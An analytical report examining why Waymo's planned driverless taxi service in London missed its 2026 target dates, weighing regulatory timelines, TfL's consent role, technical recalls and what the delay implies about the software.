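The reported target dates for London did not all agree, and ranged from a passenger pilot in April to a launch in the fourth quarter. In mid-April, *DfT sets out criteria for companies planning fully driverless pilots* (Huseyin, 2026) still gave September for a fully driverless service. Waymo announced that week only that it aimed to open that year.

| Target | What had happened by then |
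|---|---|
| Passenger pilot in April | The software was driving with safety drivers; the permit scheme had not opened |
| Driverless service in September | No operator had a listing; Wayve and Uber had opened with human drivers |
| Driverless service in the fourth quarter, or "this year" | No listing, permit or consent request reported by late November |

The last target has not formally expired, but Waymo would need all its approvals within weeks to meet it. If DVSA had asked for TfL's consent on 1 December, TfL could have taken until 11 January to reply.

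### Explanations for the delay

Unfinished rules explain the missed April date well. The permit regulations took effect on 15 May and applications opened on 22 May, so no company could have had an APS permit in April. A launch by the end of September was barely realistic, because that was just under 19 weeks after applications opened and TfL may use six of those weeks. That left the two agencies about 13 weeks to assess a kind of vehicle they had never approved, with no time for driverless tests before the launch.

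The rules are a weaker explanation for the delay since then. The government said in October that permits do not legally have to wait for TfL's promised guidance on how it will decide. The VCA does not need that guidance either to judge whether a car can drive itself. TfL has given no date for the guidance, and the industry body techUK has asked for clear expectations as early as possible.

The dispute over who decides began before the scheme opened. *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London* (Stonham, 2026) described growing tension between the government and TfL in April. Kersley blames the delay partly on infighting at TfL and a power struggle in City Hall. TfL could have slowed the process informally, because companies have good reason to settle its objections before DVSA asks for a formal answer. But if nobody had asked TfL for consent, as it reported in October,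 it cannot have blocked Waymo by refusing.

Technical problems may also have contributed, as Kersley lists "tech hiccups" among the causes. Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, describes overtaking a test car that had stopped in a one-way street, apparently because its software could not determine whether a car that was parking was in its way. Wolmar is a long-standing sceptic and does not name the operator, so his account is very weak evidence about Waymo.

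Waymo's US recalls are better evidence that its system needed more work. One involved a fault with police hand signals, which a competent driver must be able to follow in any city. That fault would be a good reason for the VCA to ask for more tests, but no public document shows that it has. The recall also came on 20 November, too late to explain why Waymo missed its September target.

Nobody outside the process knows whether Waymo has applied. If it hasn't, it may still be gathering evidence or holding the long discussions that officials expect before an application. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* calls for "significant pre-engagement" with three public bodies. The rules are therefore the best-supported reason for the first missed dates. The public evidence doesn't strongly favour any one explanation for the delay since September.

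### What the delay implies about the software

Wayve, which developed its system in London, also had no listing by early September. Training in American cities cannot explain Wayve's delay, and a delay that affects every company is poor evidence that Waymo's software has adapted badly.

It isn't evidence that the software has adapted well, either, because outsiders can't easily tell whether Waymo is ready and waiting for officials or using the extra time to fix its driving.

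The delay is only weak evidence that the system has adapted badly to London, as some invented probabilities illustrate. Because the scheme is so new, a system that had adapted well might have a 90% chance of still being unlisted in early December, while one that had adapted badly might have a 98% chance. On those numbers, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should raise the probability of bad adaptation only from 50% to 52%.

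A listing would be much more informative. With the same numbers, it would raise the probability of good adaptation from 50% to 83%, because a badly adapted system would seldom be listed. But the VCA would judge the system after its London training, and only on the streets in the application. Waymo could pass even if its American software had driven poorly when it first arrived in London.
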